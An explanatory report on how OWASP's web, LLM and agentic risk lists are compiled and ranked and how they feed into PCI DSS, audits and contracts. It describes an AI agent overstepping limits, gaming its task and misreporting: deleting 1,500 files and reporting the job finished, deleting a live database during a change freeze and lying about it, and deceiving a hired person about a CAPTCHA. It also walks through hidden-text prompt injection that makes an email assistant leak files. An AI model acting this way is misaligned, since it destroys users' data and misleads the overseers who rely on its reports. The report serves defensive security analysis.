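# How practitioner risk lists shape which AI agent failures get defended against

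## Risk lists, AI agents and two kinds of agent failure

A risk list is a short, usually ranked list of the dangers that a community of security practitioners considers most important. The best known is the Top 10 of web application risks, published since 2003 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP now has a similar list for software that runs on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Since December 2025 it has also had one for AI agents, systems in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. A company that uses agents has to decide what to protect them from. Its budget is limited, its security staff may know little about agents, and a list of ten dangers is free to download. This report examines how much such lists influence that decision.

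People involved with the lists recommend them as a place to start. OWASP (2025) offers the agentic list as "a clear starting point" for reducing the risks of agents. In the launch announcement from OWASP (2025), Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who sat on the list's expert review board, called it a foundation "you can safely anchor your security attention to". Jason Rebholz, head of the security company Evoke, said in a statement that OWASP (2026) published in September that security teams are "sprinting" to understand agents and that OWASP "continues to be the first stop". Both have an interest in promoting the work, since Anderson helped to review the list and Rebholz's company sponsors the project. OWASP also reports more than 10,000 downloads of its revised LLM list in the first 48 hours, which shows attention to the list but not what anybody then defended against.

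### Lists, taxonomies, standards and controls

Supporters of risk lists have hoped from the start that the lists would steer attention and money. When OWASP announced its first Top 10 in January 2003, Jeffrey Williams of Aspect Security praised it for drawing attention to "often overlooked" risks and criticised where organisations spent their security money, according to the copy of the announcement in Creativyst's *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (2003). Six years later, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released a list of the 25 most serious programming errors. Its backers wanted buyers to write it into software contracts, programmers to learn from it, and owners of old software to use it to decide what to repair first. SANS predicted that it would "change the way organizations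 buy software, right away", a claim that Route Fifty's *List creates software security squabble* criticised as oversold.

| Date | Publication | Compiled by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | OWASP Top 10 (the web list) | OWASP | Ten risks to web applications; eighth edition in 2025 |
| January 2009 | CWE/SANS Top 25 | SANS Institute and MITRE | 25 programming errors |
| 2023 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (the LLM list) | OWASP | Ten risks to applications that use large language models |
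| February 2025 | Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations | OWASP | A taxonomy of threats to agents; 17 threats in the version of December 2025 |
| December 2025 | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (the agentic list) | OWASP | Ten risks to AI agents |
| August 2026 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | OWASP | The revised LLM list |

Unlike the others, the February 2025 publication is a taxonomy, a fuller and usually unranked classification meant to cover every risk of a certain type. MITRE maintains a very large taxonomy of software flaws, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The CWE had 968 entries when the latest web list came out, according to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), and the list's ten categories cover 248 of them, leaving out about three quarters.

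The categories are broad. "Injection" alone covers 38 weaknesses, from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that other visitors' browsers will run, to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. OWASP describes cross-site scripting as frequent and fairly mild, and SQL injection as rarer and more damaging. The categories have also widened over the years. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a penetration tester's history of the web list, counts 12 categories added since 2003 and only 7 removed, so OWASP had to merge older entries to make room.

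Critics objected early on to what such lists leave out. Gwyn Fisher, chief technology officer of the software company Klocwork, said of the Top 25 that "what's outside that list is just as important as what made the cut". Route Fifty's columnist replied that any list leaves things out, and that the compilers had clearly judged the items they included to matter more. Both have a point, though neither had evidence for it. But the practical worry is that readers who have dealt with the ten or 25 entries may treat the remaining risks as less urgent, or forget that there are any.

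A standard, unlike a list, consists of requirements that somebody can check. OWASP calls its web list "primarily an awareness document", but acknowledges that organisations have used it as a standard from the beginning. Several entries are hard to test. Most testing can't detect insecure design, and an assessor has to interview people and review how they handled past incidents to find out whether a company's security logging works in practice. For testing, OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes that document as a set of concrete requirements for code reviews, testing and procurement.

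A control is the safeguard itself. For example, a web shop's search box might let visitors slip commands into its database. The web list includes this flaw among the 38 under "Injection", while the CWE dictionary gives it its own entry. A standard would require the shop's code to keep visitors' text separate from database commands, and the control is the code that does so. OWASP has been building the same layers for agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counts five connected documents, covering a threat taxonomy, a method for modelling threats, security controls, the ranked Top 10 and a mapping to regulation. In September 2026 OWASP also announced the donation of an Agent Control Standard, meant to enforce limits while an agent is running.

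### What tools, memory and permissions change

An ordinary chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is over. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the taxonomy in the table, describes an agent by its planning, memory and use of tools. A tool is anything the model can use to act, such as a web browser, a database or an email account. This arrangement allows a kind of failure that code review will miss. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent may do the wrong thing even though its code is correct, because the model has misread the request, chosen the wrong tool or lost track of the context.

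Tools let an agent act on a bad output, so the mistake can do harm beyond the text itself. Tools can also combine in ways their owners did not plan for. OWASP describes an agent that retrieves sensitive data through one tool and then includes it in a reply that a user can see, even though each tool enforces its own restrictions.

An agent's memory makes the damage from an attack last longer. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent stores it. The agent then registers chartered flights as free. The attacker does not need to be present when the agent later acts on the rule.

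The third difference is authority. An agent works with delegated permissions, using either a user's own account or a machine account with its own access keys. OWASP warns that machine accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a human login. An agent with more authority than the person instructing it is also open to a classic security problem called the "confused deputy". For example, someone who isn't allowed to query a database could persuade an agent with access to do it for them, and the database would receive only a request from an authorised account.

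### One assistant, two failures

Suppose a law firm gives its staff an email assistant. The assistant reads and sends messages, moves and deletes files on the shared drive, remembers each person's preferences, and acts through the account of whoever is using it. One morning a solicitor asks for a summary of the overnight mail. A message from a stranger contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to attach the latest merger files and send them to an outside address. The assistant sends the files and then writes the summary.

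A week later the solicitor asks the assistant to sort 4,000 files into client folders by noon. Nobody has tampered with anything. Sorting them all would take until evening, so it deletes the 1,500 files that are hardest to place, sorts the rest, and reports that the job is finished.

The leak is a case of prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the solicitor's request and the stranger's message as the same kind of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and material to read. The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the assistant, and indirect if, like the stranger, the attacker plants them in an email, document or web page that the model will read later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*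 (2026) defines prompt injection more broadly, to include a legitimate user's input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That definition blurs the distinction between the law firm's two failures, which the narrower one preserves. The agentic list calls it goal hijack when an attacker redirects an agent's objective or plan, as happened here.

No attacker was involved in the deletion. One explanation is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The solicitor wanted the files put in order and assumed they would still exist afterwards, but the assistant acted as if its aim were to have nothing left to sort by noon. "Aim" here describes a pattern in what the system does, whether or not it wants anything.

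Such a pattern can come from reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. If the developer trained the assistant on thousands of practice jobs and scored each by how few files remained unsorted at the deadline, deleting a file would improve the score as much as filing it, and training would reinforce whatever scored well. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent that marks a task complete without solving it. It also describes an agent that sends out spam to maximise "email responses", which it classes as goal misgeneralization, where a model learns an aim that worked well enough in training but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. *OWASP ASI10*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes a more damaging case in which an agent told to cut costs deletes a company's backups because that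 saves the most money.

The same 1,500 files could also have been deleted through plain error, perhaps because the assistant mistook them for duplicates. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". In a plain error, the system is working towards the intended result but acting on a false belief, so correcting the belief changes the behaviour. An assistant that learned the files were not duplicates would leave them alone, whereas a misaligned one could have every fact right and still delete them. *AgentDoG2* (2026), which classifies the risks of long agent tasks, makes a similar distinction. It has one category for an agent that treats a failed operation as completed despite trustworthy inputs, and another for an agent that extends its own tools or persistence beyond what its task authorises, with nobody pressing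 it to.

Both of the law firm's failures resemble real events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed records, opens with these two events. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything. The catalogue counts this as a demonstration because no one documented harm to a customer. In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, after repeated instructions to change nothing. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) uses the Copilot case to illustrate the first entry on its list and the Replit case to illustrate the last, "Rogue Agents".

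It is hard to tell from public accounts whether the Replit deletion was error or misalignment. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, explains that the agent hallucinated a maintenance task and carried it out, which sounds like error. But he also attributes to Replit's chief executive the statement that the agent "hid it and lied about it", which sounds more like misalignment. The deletion itself is consistent with both. It is more practical to sort incidents by whether an adversary triggered the failure, as Kumar and colleagues do. They class 92 of their records as "safety failures", meaning that no adversary triggered them. Their records are a selected collection, so this figure doesn't measure how common such failures are. "Failure without an attacker" is a useful term because it covers both error and misalignment.

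OWASP draws this line less consistently in its own taxonomy. The summary table describes "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" as arising "without direct malicious input" and separates them from random error. The longer description of the same threat, later in the document, begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or an agent's tendency to get round constraints, but most of the scenarios beneath it involve no attacker. In one, a trading system breaks rules to meet its profit targets. In another, an agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and claims to have poor eyesight. A security team that started from the longer description might look for an intruder. That would be a mistake for the law firm, because a filter for hostile text might have caught the stranger's email but could not have protected the 1,500 files. A limit on what the assistant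 may delete would have helped protect them.

A list could influence whether the firm has the filter, the limit, both or neither. An auditor or a large client might ask about the listed risks, and the firm would then work on those first. Vendors might design products around the entries, so the protections on sale would follow the list regardless of what the firm needs. The firm's head of security might find it easier to get money for a risk near the top than for one that no list mentions. A risk that is omitted, or covered only by a broad entry, might end up with no audit question, product or budget, even if nobody decided to ignore it. Influence could also run the other way. If practitioners mostly list what they already guard against, the firm's defences would resemble the list even if nobody there had read it.

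## How the lists are compiled and ranked

A risk's place on an OWASP list depends on how OWASP compiled that list. The web list relies mostly on test results from security companies, the LLM list mostly on a vote, and the agentic list on the judgement of its contributors and reviewers. None of these methods measures danger directly. Test results show what testers can find, and votes show what practitioners worry about.

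### Counting weaknesses in web applications

OWASP starts each edition of the web list with a public call for data. Most of the firms that respond are software testing companies. Others run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and some organisations send results from testing their own software. For the 2021 edition, OWASP asked contributors how many applications they had tested each year and in how many they had found each weakness at least once. The data covered more than 500,000 applications. The 2025 edition drew on more than 2.8 million, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing for AI applications.

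OWASP uses these numbers to calculate an incidence rate, the share of tested applications that have a given weakness. The rate ignores how often the weakness occurs within one application, because that number depends heavily on whether a scanner or a person did the testing. An automated scanner reports every instance of cross-site scripting it can find, sometimes thousands in one application. A human tester usually stops after three or four, having seen that the problem affects the whole site. For example, a scanner might report 4,000 instances in one web shop, while a person testing another shop reports three, plus a flaw that lets customers change their own prices. Cross-site scripting would lead the pricing flaw by 4,003 to 1 if OWASP counted findings, but it leads by only 2 to 1 when OWASP counts applications.

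The way OWASP requests data also affects which weaknesses contributors report. Before 2021, it asked them about a prescribed set of about 30 weaknesses. They could add others but rarely did. When OWASP dropped the prescribed set, the data grew to cover almost 400 weaknesses, and by 2025 it covered 589.

OWASP then groups the weaknesses into categories, by cause where possible. In 2021, for example, it replaced "Sensitive Data Exposure", which describes a result, with "Cryptographic Failures", a common cause of that result. The grouping takes judgement and can affect whether a weakness gets its own entry. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf, had its own entry in 2021, but in 2025 OWASP made it part of "Broken Access Control". OWASP uses the severity scores in public vulnerability records to estimate how easily attackers can exploit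 each category and how much damage they could do.

The biggest problem with the data is that most of it comes from automated tools, as OWASP acknowledges. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 applications, 200 fail to check who is allowed to approve a refund, and 100 have cross-site scripting. Scanners catch 5% of the refund flaws, because they don't know the company's rules on refunds, and 90% of the cross-site scripting. The data would then show 10 applications with the refund flaw and 90 with cross-site scripting, so the refund flaw would look one-ninth as common when it is actually twice as common.

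Test data also lags behind new risks, because somebody has to notice a new kind of flaw, work out how to test for it, automate the test and run it on many applications before the flaw shows up in the figures. OWASP therefore reserves two places on its list for risks that practitioners choose in a survey. In 2021 server-side request forgery came first in the survey and took tenth place on the list, though test data showed it was fairly uncommon. Security logging failures took ninth place. In 2025 half of the respondents put software supply chain failures first, meaning compromised or outdated components that a company gets from others. OWASP placed these failures third on the list. It had little test data on them, which it attributed to the difficulty of testing for them. Logging failures again got in through the survey, and OWASP expects them always to be under-represented in the data.

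The survey is a sensible but partial correction. Practitioners can report things that scanners miss, but they also learn about risks from their tools, their clients and earlier editions of the list, so their answers aren't independent of what the industry already looks for.

### The draft entry of 2017

OWASP formalised much of this procedure because of a dispute over the 2017 edition. In April 2017 it released a draft with a new seventh entry, "Insufficient Attack Protection", arguing that most applications can't detect, block or respond to attacks. The remedies it proposed included web application firewalls, which filter traffic before it reaches an application, and runtime application self-protection, which monitors an application from inside while it runs.

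Critics objected that this entry described a missing safeguard, whereas the other entries described weaknesses in the application itself. An application without any flaws could fail on it, while a badly written one could pass by adding a product.

The critics also objected to the entry's source. It had been suggested by Contrast Security, which sells runtime self-protection. Jeff Williams, the company's co-founder and technology chief, had helped create the web list and had praised its first edition in 2003. The critics thought a list that buyers treated as neutral was about to steer them toward one kind of product. That doesn't prove that anyone proposed the entry to sell something, since many applications do fail to notice attacks, and a company that works on the problem is likely to think it important. But buyers couldn't tell which motive was behind the proposal, and a place in the Top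 10 was commercially valuable either way.

OWASP rejected the draft. New leaders took over the project and reopened the call for data. They also surveyed the industry about which risks to add, and more than 500 people responded. The final edition, published in November 2017, left out the disputed entry and included two from the survey: "Insecure Deserialization", which concerns software that rebuilds objects from untrusted data, and "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring".

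These were the respondents' third and fifth choices. The leaders skipped the first (privacy violations), the second (cryptographic failures) and the fourth because they considered each to be part of an existing entry. So even with a public vote, the outcome depended on how the compilers had drawn the categories. The logging entry kept the rejected idea's call for companies to notice attacks but dropped its call to block them automatically.

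### A vote and 6,639 incidents

When OWASP launched the LLM list in 2023, it had no comparable body of test results. Steve Wilson, who founded the list and works for the security company Exabeam, said in a 2024 interview reposted by Malware News that the team had surveyed people, asking them to rank possible topics. He also promised "a significant new focus on data gathering" for the next version. Respan reports that this version still ranked its entries by vote alone. Incident data first affected the order in August 2026.

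ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes the new method in detail. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and found that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The project excluded the other 1,075, about one in seven. The practitioners' vote then counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leads gave the vote more weight because they regard the list as a product of consensus and didn't want one noisy year of data to override it.

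OWASP calls these records incidents, but many may not describe events that harmed anyone. Vulnerability databases include flaws that researchers found before any attacker did. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the incident data shows what has caused real-world harm, but that claim is too strong for the records that came from vulnerability databases.

| Entry in 2026 | What it covers | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
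|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intentions | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching people or systems that shouldn't have it | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data or components from outside | 3 | 4 |
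| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data or training that shapes a model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or disrupts the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Wrong output that a person or a system relies on | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and other material that users don't normally see | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search systems that select material for the model | 8 | 9 |
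| Improper output handling | Passing the model's output to other software without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Ranks are relative, so an entry can fall without the risk shrinking. Improper output handling dropped five places even as OWASP widened it to include insecure code written by AI assistants. According to Respan, the compilers preferred widening existing entries to adding thin new categories, which they thought would fragment the list. The reshuffle also changed what the labels mean. "LLM06" referred to excessive agency in 2025 and now refers to unbounded consumption, so a company that recorded only the number could check the wrong risk. Some readers may not have known there was a new edition. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, part of a Taiwanese series on AI security, found that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

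The vote and the incident data disagreed most about misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident record. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. The vote and the data agreed on excessive agency. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published by the security scanner maker Invicti, calls excessive agency's rise from sixth to third the biggest on the list, although unbounded consumption rose four places.

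That rise more likely reflects a change in practitioners' views since the previous edition, as more companies began using agents, than the new data. Respan attributes it to the agreement between the vote and the evidence, but if the two agreed, the vote alone would have put excessive agency in roughly the same place. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another security vendor's analysis, attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to the vote as well. Misinformation is therefore the only entry that the incident data clearly moved up.

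### How much a quarter of the weight can do

The project leads say that a quarter of the weight can move an entry "by a tier" if perception and evidence are far apart. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti reports a formula, but the simplest possibility is easy to work through. As an illustration, suppose that every entry gets a vote score V and an incident score D, both between 0 and 1, and that its final score is

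0.75 × V + 0.25 × D.

Because the incident data has a third of the vote's weight, an entry that trails another in the vote can only overtake it if its lead in the data is more than three times the gap in the vote. The largest possible lead in the data is 1, so incident data cannot overturn a gap in the vote larger than one third.

For example, suppose A has a vote score of 0.9 and no recorded incidents, and B has the highest possible incident score. If B's vote score is 0.5, its final score is 0.625, below A's 0.675. If B's vote score is 0.6, its final score is 0.70, and it ranks above A.

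Judging by the published ranking, OWASP probably didn't do this by averaging each entry's positions in the two rankings with the same weights. Misinformation's place is consistent with that method. If it was ninth in the vote and first in the data, its average would be 7, and it finished seventh. But prompt injection, which was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, would have an average of at least 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed, would have an average of 2 if it was second in both, and it would have taken first place.

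A blend of scores could still produce the published order if prompt injection won the vote by enough. With votes weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, a perfect vote score and an incident score of zero would give it 0.75. Sensitive information disclosure would then rank lower only if its vote score trailed by more than a third of its own incident score. If its incident score was 0.9, for example, its vote score would have to be below 0.7. Alternatively, the compilers may have kept prompt injection at the top by judgement. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determines every final rank, but Invicti describes OWASP's explanation for the low incident count as the main reason the entry stays first, and no such explanation would have been needed if the scores had already put it there.

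### Does good defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). On this view, the count reflects how much companies put into defence, and injection is still as dangerous as voters think.

Defence could be what keeps the count low, just as a town with an excellent fire service loses few houses to fire but still needs its fire stations. If so, companies' own logs should show many attempted injections and few successful ones. Organisations with weak defences should have more incidents per AI system than those with strong ones, and the number of incidents per system should have fallen as defences spread. The reported figures don't show whether any of these predictions hold.

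Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP wrote its first list. If so, recorded injections were already rare before companies had spent much on stopping them, which isn't encouraging for OWASP. This doesn't refute the explanation that defenses keep the count low, because there were also far fewer AI applications to attack at the time, but it does show that a low count can have other causes.

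The list's own advice is also hard to reconcile with successful prevention. It advises companies to assume that the model will be fooled, and Wilson says that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. If attackers were using this route often, it should be producing incidents. OWASP could reply that the defence works at a later stage. An injection may fool the model, but if the model has no access to anything valuable, nothing bad happens and nobody files a report. That is plausible for well-run companies, but OWASP would need evidence that enough companies limit access in this way to push the most feared risk out of the top ten.

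The low count could have other causes. The simplest is that attackers rarely use prompt injection, perhaps because using stolen passwords is easier. A company may also never find out that white text in an email caused a leak, and if it does, it has little reason to publish the finding. Vulnerability databases also classify flaws by what is wrong with the code. If a manipulated model writes a harmful command and the surrounding software runs it, the database may record a code-injection flaw but not the manipulation of the model.

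How the records are classified may matter even more. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 list that arranges the entries in rings, with the ways into a system in the outer ring, the conditions that make an attack worse in the middle ring, and the resulting harm at the centre. One attack can therefore involve several entries. In the law firm's leak, the stranger's email was a prompt injection, the assistant's broad access to files was excessive agency, and the outcome was a disclosure of sensitive information. A classifier limited to one label might well pick the outcome, since reports usually describe that in most detail. Injections would then be counted under disclosure or excessive agency, which both rank high in the incident data, instead of under prompt injection.

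OWASP could check this in its existing records by reading a sample of the cases under disclosure and excessive agency and counting how many began with injected text. If many did, the classification would explain much of the gap, and prompt injection would deserve its rank for a different reason from the one OWASP gives. If hardly any did, either the defences are working or voters are overestimating the risk, and data on attempted attacks would help show which.

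Another problem is that OWASP takes the low incident count for prompt injection as a sign of good defence and the high count for misinformation as a sign of danger. With this reasoning, incident data can raise an entry that practitioners neglect but can hardly ever lower one that they fear. Heavy spending on defence doesn't always make a risk disappear from the data. Companies have spent heavily on preventing data leaks for decades, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high in the incident record.

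The high count for misinformation is also weak evidence for Mend.io's conclusion that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The count doesn't measure cost, and it could include cases in which somebody deliberately fed the model false material. It may also depend on the mix of sources. Vulnerability databases don't usually record wrong answers from chatbots, so most of these cases presumably came from the database of AI harms. Misinformation would probably have ranked even higher if OWASP had taken more records from that database and fewer from the others, and lower with the opposite mix.

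Still, Mend.io has a good point about the voters. Security practitioners spend their working lives thinking about attackers, and they gave a low rank to the entry that most often describes a system failing by itself. Because their vote carries three quarters of the weight, the list will tend to reflect their focus on attackers even when the incident record supports a different ranking.

### The agentic list

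OWASP published the agentic list eight months before it first used incident data in the LLM list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario led the work on the agentic list, and more than 100 people contributed. An expert review board then evaluated it. The board included people from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Other members, such as Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, came from companies that sell security products.

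The contributors built on OWASP's taxonomy of 17 threats to agents, reducing it to ten entries by combining some threats and leaving others without their own entry. They made these choices through discussion and expert review. OWASP reported no incident count behind the order, and it probably had none, because Wilson told ReversingLabs that the 2026 LLM list was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions. The agentic list cites real cases, including the Copilot leak and the Replit deletion. These cases show that a type of failure can happen, but not that it happens more often than the type ranked below it. The catalogue by Kumar and colleagues might have helped compare frequencies, but it came out only in 2026.

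Relying on expert judgement was reasonable because agents were new and few companies had used them for long. Waiting for reliable statistics would have delayed the list until after many of the decisions it was meant to inform. The reviewers from public institutions also provided some protection against the problem of 2017, because vendors had to convince people with nothing to sell to include the risks they favoured.

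Vendors are closely involved in OWASP's work on AI. OWASP's announcement of September 2026 names F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors, and in it Palo Alto Networks describes itself as a contributor to the LLM list. These companies see attacks that outsiders don't, and it would be hard to write a good list without them. But they learn from the problems their customers pay them to solve, which are mostly attacks. For the LLM list, incident data could at least raise the ranking of misinformation, which had placed near the bottom of the vote. The agentic list had no such data, so if its contributors underestimated failures that happen without an attacker, only their reviewers could have corrected them.

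## How lists enter standards, audits and contracts

OWASP describes the web list as only "the bare minimum" for a coding or testing standard. Its guidance considers eleven possible uses of the list and recommends it without reservation only for raising awareness. It rates the list as entry-level for training, a bare minimum for code review and penetration testing, and occasionally useful for design. For every use except awareness, OWASP prefers its Application Security Verification Standard, partly because testers can't easily test for some of the listed risks, such as insecure design.

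Andrew van der Stock, who wrote the 2007 edition of the OWASP Top 10, was at first pleased to see a standard cite the list. In *PCI*, a mailing-list post of February 2005, he reported that the payment card industry had published a security standard and that "they mention OWASP Top 10 explicitly! Yay!" In Pivot Point Security's *You Should Probably Rethink How You're Using the OWASP Top 10* (2020), he recalls opening the 2007 edition with a notice that asked readers not to use it as a standard. They used it as one anyway, and he thinks this was partly because the format was approachable. With only ten items, "people think, 'That's all I need to do.'"

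### The payment card standard

Businesses that handle card payments must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A council founded by Visa, Mastercard and three other card brands now maintains it. In September 2006, a web security specialist noted that the standard still recommended the OWASP Top 10 to software developers, even though the people behind the list said it had a different purpose (Grossman, 2006).

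singhshardul (2007), in *Application Security*, quotes the secure-coding rule of that time, requirement 6.5. Companies had to develop web applications from guidelines "such as" OWASP's, and also had to prevent a numbered set of weaknesses. The set began with unvalidated input, broken access control and broken authentication, in the same order as the web list's 2004 edition. A company could therefore choose other guidelines, but it still had to deal with OWASP's entries.

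A note in version 1.2.1 of the standard also required companies to use the current version of "the OWASP guide" whenever OWASP updated it. In *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10*, Coates (2009) concluded that the next Top 10 would change what companies had to do as soon as OWASP released the final text. The wording was somewhat ambiguous, since OWASP also published a longer development guide. If Coates was right, a volunteer project could change the rules for everyone who took card payments, without any decision by the card brands.

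The PCI Security Standards Council later loosened this link. Its *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) lists the OWASP guide as one of several examples of good practice, alongside the SANS Top 25. Companies still had to keep up with current practice, but a new OWASP edition no longer defined it on its own.

In 2006 the card industry added requirement 6.6 to its security standard. Once it became binding after June 2008, companies had to either have specialists review all their custom code for common vulnerabilities or install a web application firewall. Ristic (2008), in *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls*, expected most companies to choose the firewall, because a full code review is slow and expensive. He had created a well-known open-source firewall, but he thought companies should do both.

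The PCI Security Standards Council agreed that having both an application review and a web application firewall would be ideal, but accepted that many companies couldn't afford both. Its paper *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) made the review option easier by letting companies use an automated scanner or have their own staff assess the application, as long as those staff were independent of the developers. The council also recommended that a firewall be able to react to the threats in the OWASP Top 10, requirement 6.5, or both. The OWASP Top 10, which was intended to educate developers, had become part of a product specification, and a market for such products followed.

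The two options protect against different things. Out-Law, a legal news service, pointed out that a company with only a firewall would struggle to meet the rule on insecure storage. A firewall in front of a web shop does nothing about card numbers that the shop stores unencrypted.

Version 4 of the standard changed both requirements. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) replaces the numbered weaknesses with five broad classes of attack: injection, and attacks on data structures, cryptography, business logic and access control. This requirement, which doesn't name OWASP, also obliges companies to cover any other vulnerability they have themselves ranked as high-risk.

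Since 31 March 2025, companies have no longer been able to choose between a review and a firewall. They must protect every public-facing web application with an automated tool that detects and prevents attacks, such as a web application firewall. They must also review custom code before releasing it, but they can use automated tools for that. The new rule resembles "Insufficient Attack Protection", the draft entry that OWASP dropped from its web list in 2017 after critics objected that it favoured certain products. The web list shaped the early versions of PCI DSS, but by version 4 the council was making its own decisions.

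### What an auditor can accept as evidence

Under the 2018 version, an assessor had to read the company's development policies and interview its staff to confirm that programmers guarded against injection by validating input and using parameterised queries. A parameterised query sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so text typed into a search box can't become part of the command.

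An auditor who doubts the paperwork can check it against the software. They can search the code for database commands that include text typed by customers, or type a quotation mark into the search box and see whether the database returns an error. Two competent testers would usually reach the same conclusion.

Insecure design is much harder to check. Suppose a web shop emails 20% discount codes to its customers, and nobody thinks to limit how many codes a customer can use on one order. Someone who has collected five codes pays nothing. The software meets its specification, so a scanner finds no error. An auditor could ask for a record of the meeting where staff discussed how customers might abuse the discounts, but would then have to judge how good the discussion was, because the shop could have excellent records and still have missed the problem.

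The closest equivalent in version 4 is the class of attacks on business logic. The council tells assessors to check this class the same way they check injection, by examining the documented procedures and interviewing the developers. A company can therefore pass on both with similar paperwork, but assessors have a cheap and reliable way to find out whether the paperwork is accurate only for injection.

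Passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety. Out-Law reported that hackers stole 4.2 million card numbers from Hannaford Bros., a US supermarket chain, after it had passed its PCI audit. One breach can't show how well the audits worked in general, since nobody hears about the attacks they prevented.

### Government guidance and purchasing contracts

England's National Health Service treats the web list more as advice. Organisations that handle NHS patient data assess themselves with an online toolkit, and the NHS's *OWASP Top 10 vulnerabilities* explains three of the toolkit's items. The guidance calls the list "a good starting point" and tells organisations to work with their web developers "to assure compliance". It also tells them to have all their web servers or sites penetration-tested and to have a senior manager oversee the repairs. An assessor can verify these two steps more easily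 than compliance with the list, because they can ask for the test report and the record of repairs.

This NHS page was last edited in October 2025 but still gives the 2017 edition of OWASP's list as its example of the latest, although OWASP published another in 2021. Public bodies that rely on the page could easily be using an old list, whereas under Coates's reading of PCI DSS a merchant had to follow each new edition immediately.

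Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority uses stronger language. Under its template for a secure-coding standard, organisations "must" implement mitigations in their critical systems for the risks in another OWASP Top 10, which covers application programming interfaces (APIs). However, the template applies only to organisations that adopt it.

A purchasing contract can make a list binding without any regulator. New York State planned to do this with the CWE/SANS Top 25 as soon as the list came out in January 2009. Will Pelgrin, the head of the state's cyber security office, had drafted contract language with Jim Routh, the security chief of a financial clearing company. *New York Plans Application Security Program* (InternetNews.com) reported that vendors would have to analyse the 25 errors and document that they had mitigated them. Route Fifty's *New York adds security requirement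 to software contracts* (2009) also described a plan, despite its headline, and reported that officials wanted the requirement in all the state's software contracts.

Frank Hayes of Computerworld doubted that vendors' own assurances would be worth much. In a column that also appeared in Computerwoche, he proposed that independent companies test the software with a free, shared set of tests. This would have helped with errors a tool can find, but the results would have depended on the quality of the tests.

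A year later the New York standards were still a draft, according to Washington Technology's *Security agencies release Top 25 programming errors* (2010). Dark Reading's *Proposal would hold software developers accountable for security bugs* (2010) quotes the central clause, which required vendors to take the Top 25 into account when assessing threats and to report any vulnerability they identified. A vendor could comply with that clause by reporting an error without fixing it. Alan Paller of SANS wanted to add a warranty that vendors would correct errors at their own expense.

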